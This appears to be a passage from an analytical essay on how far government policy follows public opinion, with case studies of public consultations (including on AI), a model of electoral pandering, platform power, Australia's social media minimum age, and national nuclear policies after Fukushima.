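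The fake comments made the consultation useless as a measure of opinion, but they probably did not decide the outcome. The FCC said it had weighed the substance of comments, not their number, and the three commissioners in the majority had opposed net neutrality rules well before the comments came in. Better information about public opinion probably would not have changed their votes. The case is a clear failure of majority congruence, though the 83 percent figure measures opinion after a briefing and may overstate how many people had a view beforehand. The FCC restored the rules in 2024, after Democrats regained a majority, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

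### Three consultations on AI

Consultations on AI have had the opposite problem, with very few replies. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three government consultations held in 2023 and 2024. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a draft national plan, and the United States about AI models that anyone can download and modify.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
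|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for comments | Nine weeks | Nine days | Five weeks |
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Residents per submission, roughly | 52,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals (36% of published submissions) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (74%) |

Aaronson and Moreno report that less than 1 percent of each population took part. The shares were far below 1 percent, at about 0.002 percent even in Australia.

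They put much of the blame on the governments, none of which did much to publicise its consultation. Colombia's science ministry did not attach its draft plan to the call for comments, and posted the call on social media five days before the deadline. The American agency asked 9 questions with 52 sub-questions, and people left most of them unanswered. Australia made the most effort, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall for 345 people.

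It is harder to establish what the governments did with the replies. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed and said the comments had improved it, but its structure and content were largely the same as the draft's. The American agency said it had listened to concerns but did not show how they affected its report. Australia published a response linking particular concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards.

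Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems fair for Colombia, where six days left little time to change anything, but harsh for Australia. In the American case, many anonymous commenters wanted AI models to remain open, and the agency recommended against restricting them for the time being. It may have reached that view without the comments, so the match does not show whether the public influenced officials or was ignored.

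In a public consultation, low turnout matters less than who replies. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure a country's opinion quite well, but 22 million comments on net neutrality could not. People who answer a technical consultation mostly have a stake in the subject or strong views about it, and more publicity would not make them representative. An agency that wants to know how many people support a rule would therefore do better to commission a survey. Consultations are still useful for learning things that a poll would not show, such as how a rule would work in a hospital or which risk the draft has missed.

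## When officials have reason to follow opinion

An official who knows what the public wants may still have little to gain from doing it. Elections are the usual motive, since voters can remove officials who ignore them, but that threat is much stronger on some policies than on others.

### Why most policies carry little weight

A voter has one vote to express views on the economy, the parties, the candidates' characters and hundreds of policies, so most policies have little effect on anyone's vote. A politician who wants to be re-elected cares less about how many people support a policy than about how many would change their vote over it.

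Suppose 70 percent of voters want safety tests for a new product and 30 percent oppose them, and that 1 in 100 supporters and 1 in 10 opponents would switch their vote over the issue. A government that requires the tests would gain 0.7 percent of the vote and lose 3 percent, so it would do better by siding with the minority.

The threat of defeat also works poorly when the main parties agree, since voters then have no one else to turn to.

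Doing what voters want can also cost money. In *Responsiveness, If You Can Afford It*, Ezrow, Hellwig and Fenzl (2019) argue that responding to voters costs a government little when the economy is growing strongly and a lot in hard times. Their comparison of voters' views and welfare policies across countries is consistent with this argument. The argument may apply less to technology, where a new rule usually costs the treasury far less than a pension increase, though a government in a recession might worry about the cost to firms.

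### The pandering model

Officials pander when they choose a popular policy that they think is wrong. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a difficult re-election campaign in 1950. Seven months after denouncing a loyalty oath for university staff, Warren proposed a similar one requiring state employees to swear they were not communists. Polls showed that the public was frightened and wanted anti-communist laws. Warren's later writings show that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably do no good.

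In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of when pandering helps an official stay in office. An official chooses between a popular policy and an unpopular one, with private evidence about which is better for the public. Competent officials have better evidence, but voters can't tell who is competent. Voters see the choice and may learn before election day whether it was right. They then keep the official if they think the challenger is less likely to be competent.

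In a hypothetical case, a company wants to sell a new product that most people favor, and an official must allow or restrict it. Voters think there is a two-in-three chance that allowing it is right. A competent official always knows the right choice, while a less competent one has evidence that points to the right choice 80 percent of the time. Voters initially think this official is as likely to be competent as not.

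If officials follow their evidence, competent ones allow such products 67 percent of the time and less competent ones 60 percent. Allowing the product is therefore a weak sign of competence. It raises voters' estimate of the chance that the official is competent from 50 to 53 percent, while restricting the product lowers it to 45 percent. If voters learn that the official was right, the estimate rises to 56 percent under either policy. If they learn that the official was wrong, it falls to zero.

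If voters put the challenger's chance of being competent at 50 percent, an official who allows the product keeps office unless voters learn that allowing it was a mistake, while an official who restricts it keeps office only if voters learn that restricting it was right. Shotts and Scott Ashworth, who built a later version of the model, call this an "asymmetric burden of proof", as Snyder reports.

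Consider a less competent official whose evidence says that the product is harmful. Combining that evidence with the initial odds, the official should think that restriction is right with probability

(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 2/3

Let k be the chance that voters learn the truth before the election. In a level race, the official's chance of re-election is 1 − (2/3)k after allowing the product and (2/3)k after restricting it. An official who is ahead wins unless voters learn that the decision was wrong, and one who is behind wins only if they learn that it was right. The table compares a harm that would probably appear before the election (k = 0.9) with one that would probably appear afterwards (k = 0.15).

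| Official's standing | Early harm: allows | Early harm: restricts | Late harm: allows | Late harm: restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 40% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Level | 40% | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Behind | 30% | 60% | 5% | 10% |

Officials have reason to pander, by choosing a popular policy over the one more likely to be right, only when the race is close and any harm would appear after the election. In that case, allowing the product raises the chance of re-election from 10 to 90 percent but lowers the chance of choosing the right policy from 67 to 33 percent. The official will pander if they value staying in office more than about 0.42 times as much as getting the policy right. An official who is ahead can survive an unpopular decision, while one who is behind needs to be proved right and so has reason to choose the policy most likely to be right.

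Only some of the less competent officials can pander in this model, because voters take pandering into account. If all of these officials allowed the product regardless of the evidence, voters would see allowing it as a sign of incompetence, and their estimate of the chance that an official who did so was competent would fall to 40 percent.

The table assumes that voters are equally likely to learn the truth whichever policy the official chooses. That is doubtful for a dangerous product, because a product that is never sold hurts nobody, and the official who restricted it may never be proved right. Suppose voters would learn the truth 90 percent of the time if the product is on sale, but only 15 percent if it isn't. In a level race, the official then has a 40 percent chance of re-election after allowing it and a 10 percent chance after restricting it, which gives the official a reason to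 pander even though the harm would appear quickly.

The same problem can keep a bad restriction in place, because banning a safe technology stops the people who fear it from finding out that it is safe. An official who is well ahead in the polls might even restrict a product that voters like and the evidence favours, because a mistaken restriction is less likely to come to light than a mistaken approval. The 2001 model allows for cases in which officials have an electoral reason to choose a policy that is both unpopular and bad.

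In Snyder's account, Ashworth and Shotts found that a good press usually helps officials choose sound policies even when they are unpopular, by telling voters who was right, but that even unbiased commentators make mistakes. An official considering an unpopular but sound policy may fear that the press will wrongly condemn it, and choose the popular one instead. Commentators who criticise officials only when the evidence is overwhelming can leave them more room to choose the sound policy.

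### Presidents and approaching elections

Canes-Wrone and Shotts compared 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999 with regular surveys of Americans' views on spending on the same issues. Presidents seeking re-election followed opinion more closely when the election was near. Presidents whose approval was well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*.

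The model predicts this pattern. A president with average approval is probably in a close race, and a decision made just before an election leaves little time for its results to appear.

It is weaker evidence of pandering, because researchers can see what presidents proposed but not what they believed. A president who moves towards public opinion in an election year may think the public is right. The proposals are also positions, in the sense used earlier, because Congress decides what the government spends.

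Another finding was that presidents followed opinion more closely on issues that people knew from their everyday lives, which makes the model harder to apply to technology. The model assumes that voters have a view about the policy and will judge the official on it. That is a fair assumption for crime or schools, but often a poor one for laboratory safety rules.

Not all officials follow opinion more closely when they face a close race. In Matsusaka's study of referendum votes, state legislators in competitive seats were no more likely than others to vote with their districts. They may differ from presidents in this respect because they are less visible. Most voters know who the president is, but very few could name their state senator or say how the senator voted.

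### Quiet politics

When voters aren't paying attention to an issue, other groups usually are. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that organised business does best in such quiet politics. The main claim of Culpepper's 2011 book on the subject, as quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The book examined corporate governance rules, such as those on company takeovers, in four countries. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of the book, the outcomes were those favoured by business elites rather than by elected officials or mass parties.

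Business influence comes in large part from expertise. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that governments often hand obscure questions to expert committees, and that firms appoint many of the members or supply their own managers. Journalists also rely on businesspeople to explain technical subjects. This influence doesn't require bribery, because a minister who must decide on takeover rules that no voter has asked about will naturally listen to the people who understand them.

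Culpepper places this argument between two simpler ones. In the first, politicians compete for the median voter, so business cannot stray far from public opinion. Culpepper objects that the public can follow only a few issues at a time, and voters have little influence over policy on the rest. In the second, business has so much money that it nearly always wins. Culpepper objects that groups with less money do sometimes win, usually by getting press coverage that makes people care.

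Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a proposal. Business associations there were united against popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay, but lost both votes. They were also united against an inheritance tax, which they presented as a threat to small and medium-sized firms, and won. Business can therefore still win when an issue is highly salient, but it has to persuade the public, which is harder than persuading a committee.

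Business isn't the only beneficiary of quiet politics, either. Culpepper cites research on Denmark showing that powerful unions use the same methods.

The claim that salience itself reduces business power is hard to test, because issues often become salient through a scandal, which also reveals new facts. If a firm is found to have hidden a defect and parliament then tightens the rules, legislators may be responding to the public's anger or to what they have learned. Accidents raise the same problem. Salience also creates only an opportunity for reform. In the ECPS interview *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, Culpepper compares scandals to earthquakes that release built-up pressure. Reform then depends on people with a proposal ready, a convincing account of who is to blame, and politicians who can turn outrage into lasting rules.

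Public attention can also fade after a popular law passes. The law often leaves the details to officials, who write them after reporters have stopped covering the issue, while lobbyists keep attending the meetings.

### Platforms and their users

Some technology firms seem to do well in public disputes. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, attribute this to "platform power", as distinct from the usual sources of business influence. Most companies influence governments by lobbying and giving money, or because politicians fear that they will invest elsewhere. Google and Facebook lobby heavily, but they employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop promoting their services in a country that regulates them. Politicians instead fear their users, because a legislator who makes a popular service worse or more expensive will hear complaints from people who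 use it every day.

A company draws political power from consumers only when they both depend on it and feel affection for it. Culpepper and Thelen write that consumers depended on U.S. Steel but did not love it, and that they love Lego but do not depend on it. Consumers both depended on the big platforms and loved them. Platforms took five of the top six places in a 2018 global ranking of brands by the polling firm YouGov. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 56 percent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even at some cost to freedom of information, but only 39 percent wanted the government to do so.

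The protection fails, on this account, when people see that a company's interests conflict with their own, or start to think as citizens instead of consumers. Uber's reception in the United States and Denmark illustrates the difference. In the United States, Uber presented itself as an innovator fighting inefficient taxi monopolies. When a city threatened to regulate it, the company often added a button to its app that let customers complain to the city government. In Denmark, taxi companies suggested that Uber's drivers might be evading tax, and the largest union paid for comic videos about a man whose enthusiasm for Uber was undermining the welfare state. The videos had 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber lost the argument after it turned to paying for public services.

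It also matters where the users vote. Uber's customers mostly live in the cities that regulate it, while Airbnb's are tourists. In New York, hotel unions, hotel owners, tenants and affordable housing campaigners opposed Airbnb, and the company could not rally its guests in response because they voted elsewhere. After many cities imposed limits, Airbnb took its case to the European Commission, which answers to a much larger population that includes far more of its customers, and won rulings that restricted what cities could do.

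Officials who don't face voters give less weight to a platform's popularity. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million publicizing a free, limited version of the internet that it wanted to offer Indians. When the telecoms regulator asked for public comments, Facebook urged its users to send them. The regulator complained that the company was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against Facebook in February 2016.

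The platforms have been most vulnerable on privacy. The European Parliament was drafting a data protection law, the GDPR, when Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big technology companies. Until then, companies had lobbied hard on the draft and the public had barely noticed it. Press coverage rose sharply, and public outrage helped strengthen the law. In 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, California passed a broad privacy law within a week of its drafting.

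These cases illustrate the argument more than they test it, and Culpepper and Thelen describe their work as mainly conceptual. They picked prominent conflicts whose outcomes they already knew. Other differences, such as the strength of Danish unions, could explain some of the results. They also did not measure whether fear of users held politicians back. That would be difficult, because the clearest sign of such fear is that nobody introduces a bill.

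The protection is incomplete. As Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* notes, Google used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Parliament still passed the law in February 2021.

### Climate policy

Climate change allows a broader test of salience than single conflicts do, because public concern varies between places and has risen and fallen over decades. *The importance of salience* (Bromley-Trujillo and Poe, 2018) compares American states to study how the salience of environmental issues influences the adoption of climate policy. *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?* (Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer, 2021) examines whether changes in public demand help to explain countries' climate policies, using data that include newspaper coverage of climate change between 1995 and 2010.

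Comparing states and following one country over time each have a weakness that the other partly avoids. People in a state with many coal miners may pay less attention to climate change and also have more to lose from a carbon limit, so coal could explain both the low salience and the weak policy. Following one country over time removes that problem, because its coal deposits don't change from year to year. But newspapers write more about climate change when parliament is about to vote on it, so coverage can rise before a law passes without having caused it.

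Public support and attention may not be enough to get a bill passed. The American cap-and-trade bill was popular and prominent, but it died in the Senate. The House had passed it in June 2009, during a deep recession. If Ezrow and colleagues' findings on welfare extend to climate, doing what voters want is especially expensive in a recession.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

In November 2024 Australia became the first country to pass a national law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts and sets fines of up to A$49.5 million for those that don't, but it does not penalize children or parents.

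A minimum age for social media was popular in Australia, and the main parties agreed on it. Peter Dutton, then leader of the opposition, promised an age limit of 16 in June 2024. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced in September that the government would legislate a minimum age, and he settled on 16 in November. YouGov found 61 percent support for a ban in August and 77 percent in November.

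The government introduced the bill on 21 November, and Parliament passed it eight days later. A Senate committee gave the public one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 102 votes to 13 and the Senate by 34 to 19. An election was due by the following May.

Many specialists objected. In October more than 140 academics and organisations had signed an open letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". They worried that it would cut some children off from support and friends, and reduce the pressure on platforms to make their services safer. Supporters replied that parents acting alone could not keep their children off services that all their friends used, and that waiting for conclusive research would leave another generation exposed.

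The case has several features that make pandering attractive. The policy was popular, the election was close, many experts disagreed, and the law would not take effect until a year after it passed, so voters could not judge its results before they voted. But it was pandering only if ministers believed the ban was worse for children than the alternatives, and there is no good evidence that they did. A government that sincerely agreed with parents would have acted the same way, and perhaps just as quickly.

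The law also fits the argument about platform power. The users who stood to lose their accounts were too young to vote, while their parents could vote and mostly kept their own accounts. The debate was about protecting children, which encourages people to think as parents and citizens.

Labor won the election in May 2025 with a larger majority. It is hard to tell from the result whether the age limit won votes, because the opposition had supported it too.

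The limit took effect on 10 December 2025. By mid-January 2026 platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Australia's online safety regulator. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had more than one account. The figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, since they can also open new accounts with a false age or use services that the law doesn't cover. It will take much longer to establish whether the law improves their mental health, and there are no similar Australian children without the limit to compare them with.

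Australia's law easily meets the test of majority congruence, but it is much harder to show that public opinion caused it. Support was already at 61 percent before Albanese's announcement, which suggests that the government did not create the demand. But support then rose to 77 percent while both party leaders and newspapers were promoting the idea, so some of it may be a result of the policy. Politicians and the public were also reading the same reports about teenagers' mental health, and both may have been responding to them. To separate these explanations, one would want to know what the government would have done if support had been at 40 percent.

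Other countries soon moved in the same direction. Denmark's government reached an agreement on an age limit of 15 in November 2025, and Malaysia announced plans for a limit of 16 the same month. France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026, and Spain's prime minister proposed 16 in February. Once Australia had acted, politicians elsewhere had a model to copy and some evidence that the platforms would comply. Either might have led them to act even if opinion in their own countries had not changed, so these cases are not separate evidence that governments follow opinion.

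## Policy after an accident: nuclear power and Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down over the following days, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Governments drew different conclusions from the accident. Germany shut seven reactors within a week and voted within four months to close the rest. Switzerland and Italy gave up their plans for new reactors, while France, Britain and the United States mostly kept their existing policies.

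Countries outside Japan adopted different policies after the Fukushima accident. Because the accident was the same for all of them, their responses must partly reflect something that already differed between them, such as public opinion, the parties in power, the laws in force or the supply of other energy. These factors tend to differ together, so comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of one of them as an experiment would.

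### How far opinion moved

WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms, surveyed people in more than 40 countries between 21 March and 10 April 2011. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed 23,331 of the answers, leaving out Japan. Support for nuclear power fell from 51 percent before the accident to 46.5 percent after it. The drop was 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, but only 1 in Colombia, and support did not fall in Spain.

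Estimates of how far public support for nuclear power fell after the Fukushima accident range from about 5 points to 17. The lowest estimate comes from a survey that reminded people of the accident and then asked what they had thought before the earthquake. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) instead compares polls taken before and after the accident. Among people who gave an opinion, support fell by an average of about 9 points across 23 countries. In a larger set of 32 countries, the median fall was 16.5 points, compared with 33 after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Bauer and colleagues argue that people exaggerate when they recall how much they have changed their minds, yet the survey that relied on recall found the smallest fall. This doesn't prove them wrong, because the estimates cover different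 sets of countries.

Researchers also disagree about why support fell more in some countries than in others. Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) used the WIN-Gallup survey to test whether the drop was related to physical and institutional features of each country, such as its distance from Fukushima, its reliance on nuclear power and the freedom of its press. They found that support fell more in countries farther away. Latré and colleagues used the same survey, with a model that accounts for respondents being grouped by country, and found that support fell more in closer countries. That result disappeared when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Because the same data can produce opposite results, distance probably explains little of the difference between countries.

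Bauer and colleagues call this approach the "event and effect" model. In their own "challenge and response" model, people interpret a distant accident using the memories and beliefs about nuclear power already common in their country. The best evidence for the second model is that support tended to fall most after Fukushima in the countries where it had fallen most after Chernobyl. The correlation was 0.84, but it covers only 11 countries, and Italy may account for much of it. Support there fell by about 57 points after Chernobyl and 51 after Fukushima, far more than elsewhere in the group.

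The model's other main claim is weaker. Support for nuclear power recovered in many countries between 1996 and 2010, and Bauer and colleagues argue that a stronger recovery led to greater disappointment in 2011. A stronger recovery did go with a larger fall in support among 23 countries (a correlation of −0.73), but with a slightly smaller fall across 31 countries (0.21). Because the correlation changes sign with the choice of countries, it is weak evidence for a theory of memory. Still, national history seems a better guide than distance to how people reacted.

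Neither model explains policy. Bauer and colleagues grouped Germany, France and the United States with Denmark, which has no nuclear power plants. Support for nuclear power in the group fell by about 22 points on average, but only Germany decided to close its reactors.

### The study of 12 democracies

Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) tried to explain that difference in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*. They followed 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013 to compare what the public thought with what campaigners, parties and governments did. They used reports from national news agencies, newspaper editorials, opinion surveys, and records of legislation and parliamentary business.

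The study has two steps, because an accident must first start a public fight, which must then change policy. For the first step, Bernardi and colleagues conclude that intense protest is more likely where opponents of existing policy can link the accident to an ongoing debate and already have organisations and resources. A campaign that already has members, money and a bill to oppose can act within days, while a new one may still be getting organised when media coverage fades.

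For the second step, they conclude that policy is more likely to change when opponents mobilise intensely, the general public shares their view, and major political allies back them. A hostile public may therefore get nothing without a large party on its side, as may a determined movement that most people disagree with.

Bernardi and colleagues rightly offer these conclusions as hypotheses for later research. Three conditions that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, too many to test well with 12 countries. The conditions also influence each other. A large party is more likely to join the campaigners once polls show that the public agrees with them, so it is hard to say how much each condition contributed.

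### Germany

When the Fukushima accident happened, Germany could return to a nuclear phase-out that its government had abandoned five months earlier. A coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens had passed the phase-out law in 2002. In autumn 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Free Democrats (FDP) extended the reactors' lives. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) reports that the extension added a combined 196 years of operation to the 67 that the 17 reactors had left between them.

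The extension already went against public opinion. In *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, Meyer and Schoen (2015) used surveys that asked Germans to place themselves on a scale from −5 (shut all nuclear plants immediately) to +5 (build more). The table shows the average answers.

| | June/July 2010 | March 2011, after the accident | August/September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
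| CDU/CSU supporters | +1.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| FDP supporters | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| SPD supporters | −2.0 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| Green supporters | −3.1 | −3.9 | −3.5 |

In 2010 most of the government's own voters agreed with its nuclear policy, although the country as a whole did not. After the Fukushima accident, most of its own voters disagreed with the policy too.

The accident also came at a bad time for Merkel. Campaigners had been protesting against the extension for months, and on 12 March, the day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people joined a human chain they had already planned in the state of Baden-Württemberg. The state was due to vote on 27 March, and its CDU premier, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent supporter of the extension.

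Merkel at first said German plants were safe. On 14 and 15 March the government suspended the extension for three months and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut (Hoffman and Durlak 2016, *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*). Three days before the state election, newspapers published minutes of a private meeting at which the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, had apparently linked the suspension to the coming elections. Brüderle said the minutes misquoted him.

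Mappus lost the election despite the suspension. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 percent and took over the state government, which the CDU had led for 58 years. Nuclear power was one of several reasons for the defeat, along with a long dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart.

Merkel also asked two expert bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission found German plants much safer than Japan's and recommended no major change of policy. An ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power. Its members wrote that the "risks of nuclear energy have not changed since Fukushima", but that people now knew a major accident could happen even in a technically advanced country. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the last reactor by 2022.

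Hoffman and Durlak credit the ethics commission with a large part in the decision, which seems generous because Merkel had suspended the extension before the commission reported. They also stress Germany's growing renewable energy industry, which made an exit easier to imagine, and its historical ties with Japan, which they say helped campaigners make the accident feel relevant to Germans. The industry is the more convincing explanation, because French campaigners could also have pointed out, as German campaigners did, that Japan was a rich country with advanced engineering.

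The events were too close together to be sure that opinion moved first and policy followed. Meyer and Schoen's first survey answers after the accident date from 14 March, the day Merkel changed course, so some CDU/CSU supporters may have been following their leader. But loyalty cannot explain the whole shift, because people who supported no party also moved, by 1.5 points compared with 2.8 among CDU/CSU supporters. The accident therefore probably accounts for at least half of the CDU/CSU supporters' shift.

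Merkel's change of policy won her few new supporters, but it prevented losses. In May 2011, 72 percent of Germans doubted that the change was sincere, although 60 percent of CDU/CSU supporters believed it was. Meyer and Schoen simulated how CDU/CSU supporters would have voted if they had still seen the party as strongly in favour of nuclear power, and estimate that 9 to 14 percent would have deserted it. They put this loss at one to two percent of all voting intentions, but if about a third of voters backed the party, their own figures imply two to four percent.

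Meyer and Schoen acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Merkel acted to save votes or because she had changed her mind. Either way, she had strong electoral reasons for the decision, and they were stronger because the accident had affected opinion most among the government's own supporters.

### France, the United States and Britain

French and American officials presented the accident as a Japanese problem. Hoffman and Durlak found that both countries' safety reports attributed it to an extreme natural disaster and said little about weaknesses they might share with Japan. A task force at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and made 12 recommendations, none of which involved closing plants. French regulators ordered operators to protect vital equipment against extreme events.

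Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had reached much the same conclusion. Engineers in all three countries wanted modest improvements, so technical advice cannot explain why only Germany decided to give up nuclear power.

Support for nuclear power also fell in the United States, where 43 percent of Americans favoured building more plants in a CBS News poll shortly after the accident, down from 57 percent in 2008. But only a few protests followed, and neither major party wanted to close reactors. French protests drew between 1,000 and 5,000 people each. In the weeks around the accident, German newspapers ran 211 stories relating it to German plants, while French newspapers ran 50 relating it to French ones. Bernardi and colleagues' conditions would predict this pattern, though the newspapers may have been reflecting public concern as much as creating it.

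France passed a law in 2015 to cut nuclear power's share of its electricity from about 75 to 50 percent by 2025, as President François Hollande had promised in the 2012 campaign. Hoffman and Durlak found that the law's supporters presented it as a way to diversify the energy supply and hardly mentioned Fukushima. Parliament dropped the target in 2023, before France had come close to meeting it.

A country's need for nuclear power does not explain the pattern either. In 2009 Britain met about 80 percent of its energy needs from domestic sources, while Japan met less than 20 percent, nearly all of it with nuclear power. Yet Skea and colleagues found that by 2012 Britain was still firmly committed to new reactors and Japan was planning to give them up.

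### Japan

Before the accident, Japan's government planned to raise nuclear power from about 30 percent of electricity to 50 percent by 2030. In the summer of 2012, it asked the public to choose between no nuclear power, 15 percent, and 20 to 25 percent, in a national debate that included a deliberative poll. In such a poll, organizers survey a random sample, give some of those people information and time to talk to experts and each other, and then survey them again. The first survey reached 6,849 people, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*. Support for no nuclear power grew as participants learned more.

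Nearly half the people in a government poll that August wanted to end nuclear power by 2030, far more than chose a slower reduction. In September the government said it would aim to end nuclear power during the 2030s, but the full cabinet never approved the strategy. In December the ruling Democratic Party lost a general election heavily to the Liberal Democrats, who had built up Japan's nuclear industry over decades.

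Voters had not changed their minds about nuclear power, but many were more worried about the economy. The Liberal Democrats won 294 of the 480 seats with 28 percent of the party-list vote, and a new party that campaigned on ending nuclear power within ten years won nine. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) concludes that the public had influenced nuclear policy for the first time, but that the influence did not last because opponents of nuclear power failed to turn it into votes.

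The new government set out to restart the reactors despite majority opposition. In a March 2014 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, 59 percent opposed restarts and 28 percent supported them. The first reactor came back into service in August 2015.

In practice, Japan's nuclear policy was closer to public opinion than the government's position was. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. By 2026 it had restarted 15, including one at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of Japan's electricity in 2023. A stricter regulator, lawsuits and reluctant local governments all slowed the restarts. These obstacles gave opponents of nuclear power some of what they had failed to win at elections, but the same obstacles would have slowed the government even if the public had agreed with it.

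Kim and Chung compared Japan with Taiwan and South Korea. Conflict over nuclear power grew in all three after the accident, but policy changed most in Taiwan and least in South Korea. They attribute the differences to how complex the interests around nuclear power were and whether opponents fought at the national or local level. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they see the public's reaction as a starting point whose effect on policy depends on politics.

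### The revival of the 2020s

Support for nuclear power recovered in many countries about a decade after the accident. In the United States, it rose from 44 percent in 2016 to 61 percent in 2025, according to Gallup. Memories of Fukushima were fading and concern about climate change had grown. In Europe and Japan, the bigger shock came in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared. Several governments then changed their nuclear policies, but whether opinion or policy moved first varied by country.

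German policy barely changed as public opinion shifted towards keeping nuclear power. In August 2022, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that only 15 percent wanted the last three reactors to close at the end of the year as planned, while 41 percent wanted them to run a few months longer and another 41 percent wanted to keep using nuclear power in the long term. The government allowed three and a half extra months, and the reactors closed on 15 April 2023, when 59 percent of Germans thought the exit was wrong. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but the owners were already dismantling the plants when he took office.

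Demand for nuclear power rose as the government withdrew it, which fits the thermostatic model. But support also rose in the United States, which was not phasing out its reactors, so energy prices and climate change are at least part of the explanation.

Japan's Liberal Democrats had favoured restarting reactors since they returned to power in December 2012, well before most of the public did. In March 2022 a poll by the business newspaper *Nikkei* found a majority for restarts, and in August Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that Japan would consider building new reactors. *Asahi Shimbun* first found a majority for restarts, 51 percent to 42, in February 2023. The change in opinion probably made it easier for Kishida to announce a policy that his party already favoured. In 2025 the government dropped its official aim of depending less on nuclear power.

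National majorities have not removed local and commercial obstacles to nuclear power. In a 2025 survey of Niigata, the prefecture that contains the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, 60 percent of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met, but the governor approved the restart. The government now allows new reactors, but power companies have hesitated to build them, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung*. Chubu Electric said it would withdraw its applications to restart two reactors after manipulating earthquake data for years, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*.

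Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close its reactors by 2025. In March 2022, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, its government decided to keep two of them open for another ten years. This reversal was too fast for a slow change in public opinion to be the main cause. Voters and ministers were reacting to the same gas prices. The 2024 election then brought in a coalition more favourable to nuclear power, and parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025. Voters therefore had some part in the repeal, though they were also voting on taxes, pensions and other issues.

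Italians have twice overruled politicians who wanted nuclear power, first in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in June 2011, when a referendum stopped Silvio Berlusconi's plan to build new plants. About 94 percent voted against the plan in 2011, but turnout was only about 55 percent, so those votes came from just over half the electorate. Supporters had a reason to stay at home, because the result would not count if fewer than half the electorate voted. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a draft law to allow nuclear power again. Recent polls find Italians much more evenly divided than they were in the 2011 vote, but the government has led the campaign for a return, and it would be hard to show that it was responding to public demand.

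In Switzerland the order of events is easier to follow. Voters approved a law in 2017 that banned new nuclear plants. Right-wing parties and business representatives then gathered signatures for "Stop the Blackout", a popular initiative that would allow new plants. The government opposed the initiative but proposed lifting the ban by an ordinary law, and parliament agreed in June 2026, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Opponents collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, Le News reports in *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Voters will decide on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

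An organised minority therefore started the shift in Swiss policy, and officials followed before anyone knew whether the majority agreed. Voters will settle that question directly in the referendum, which is possible in few other countries.

### What the accident added

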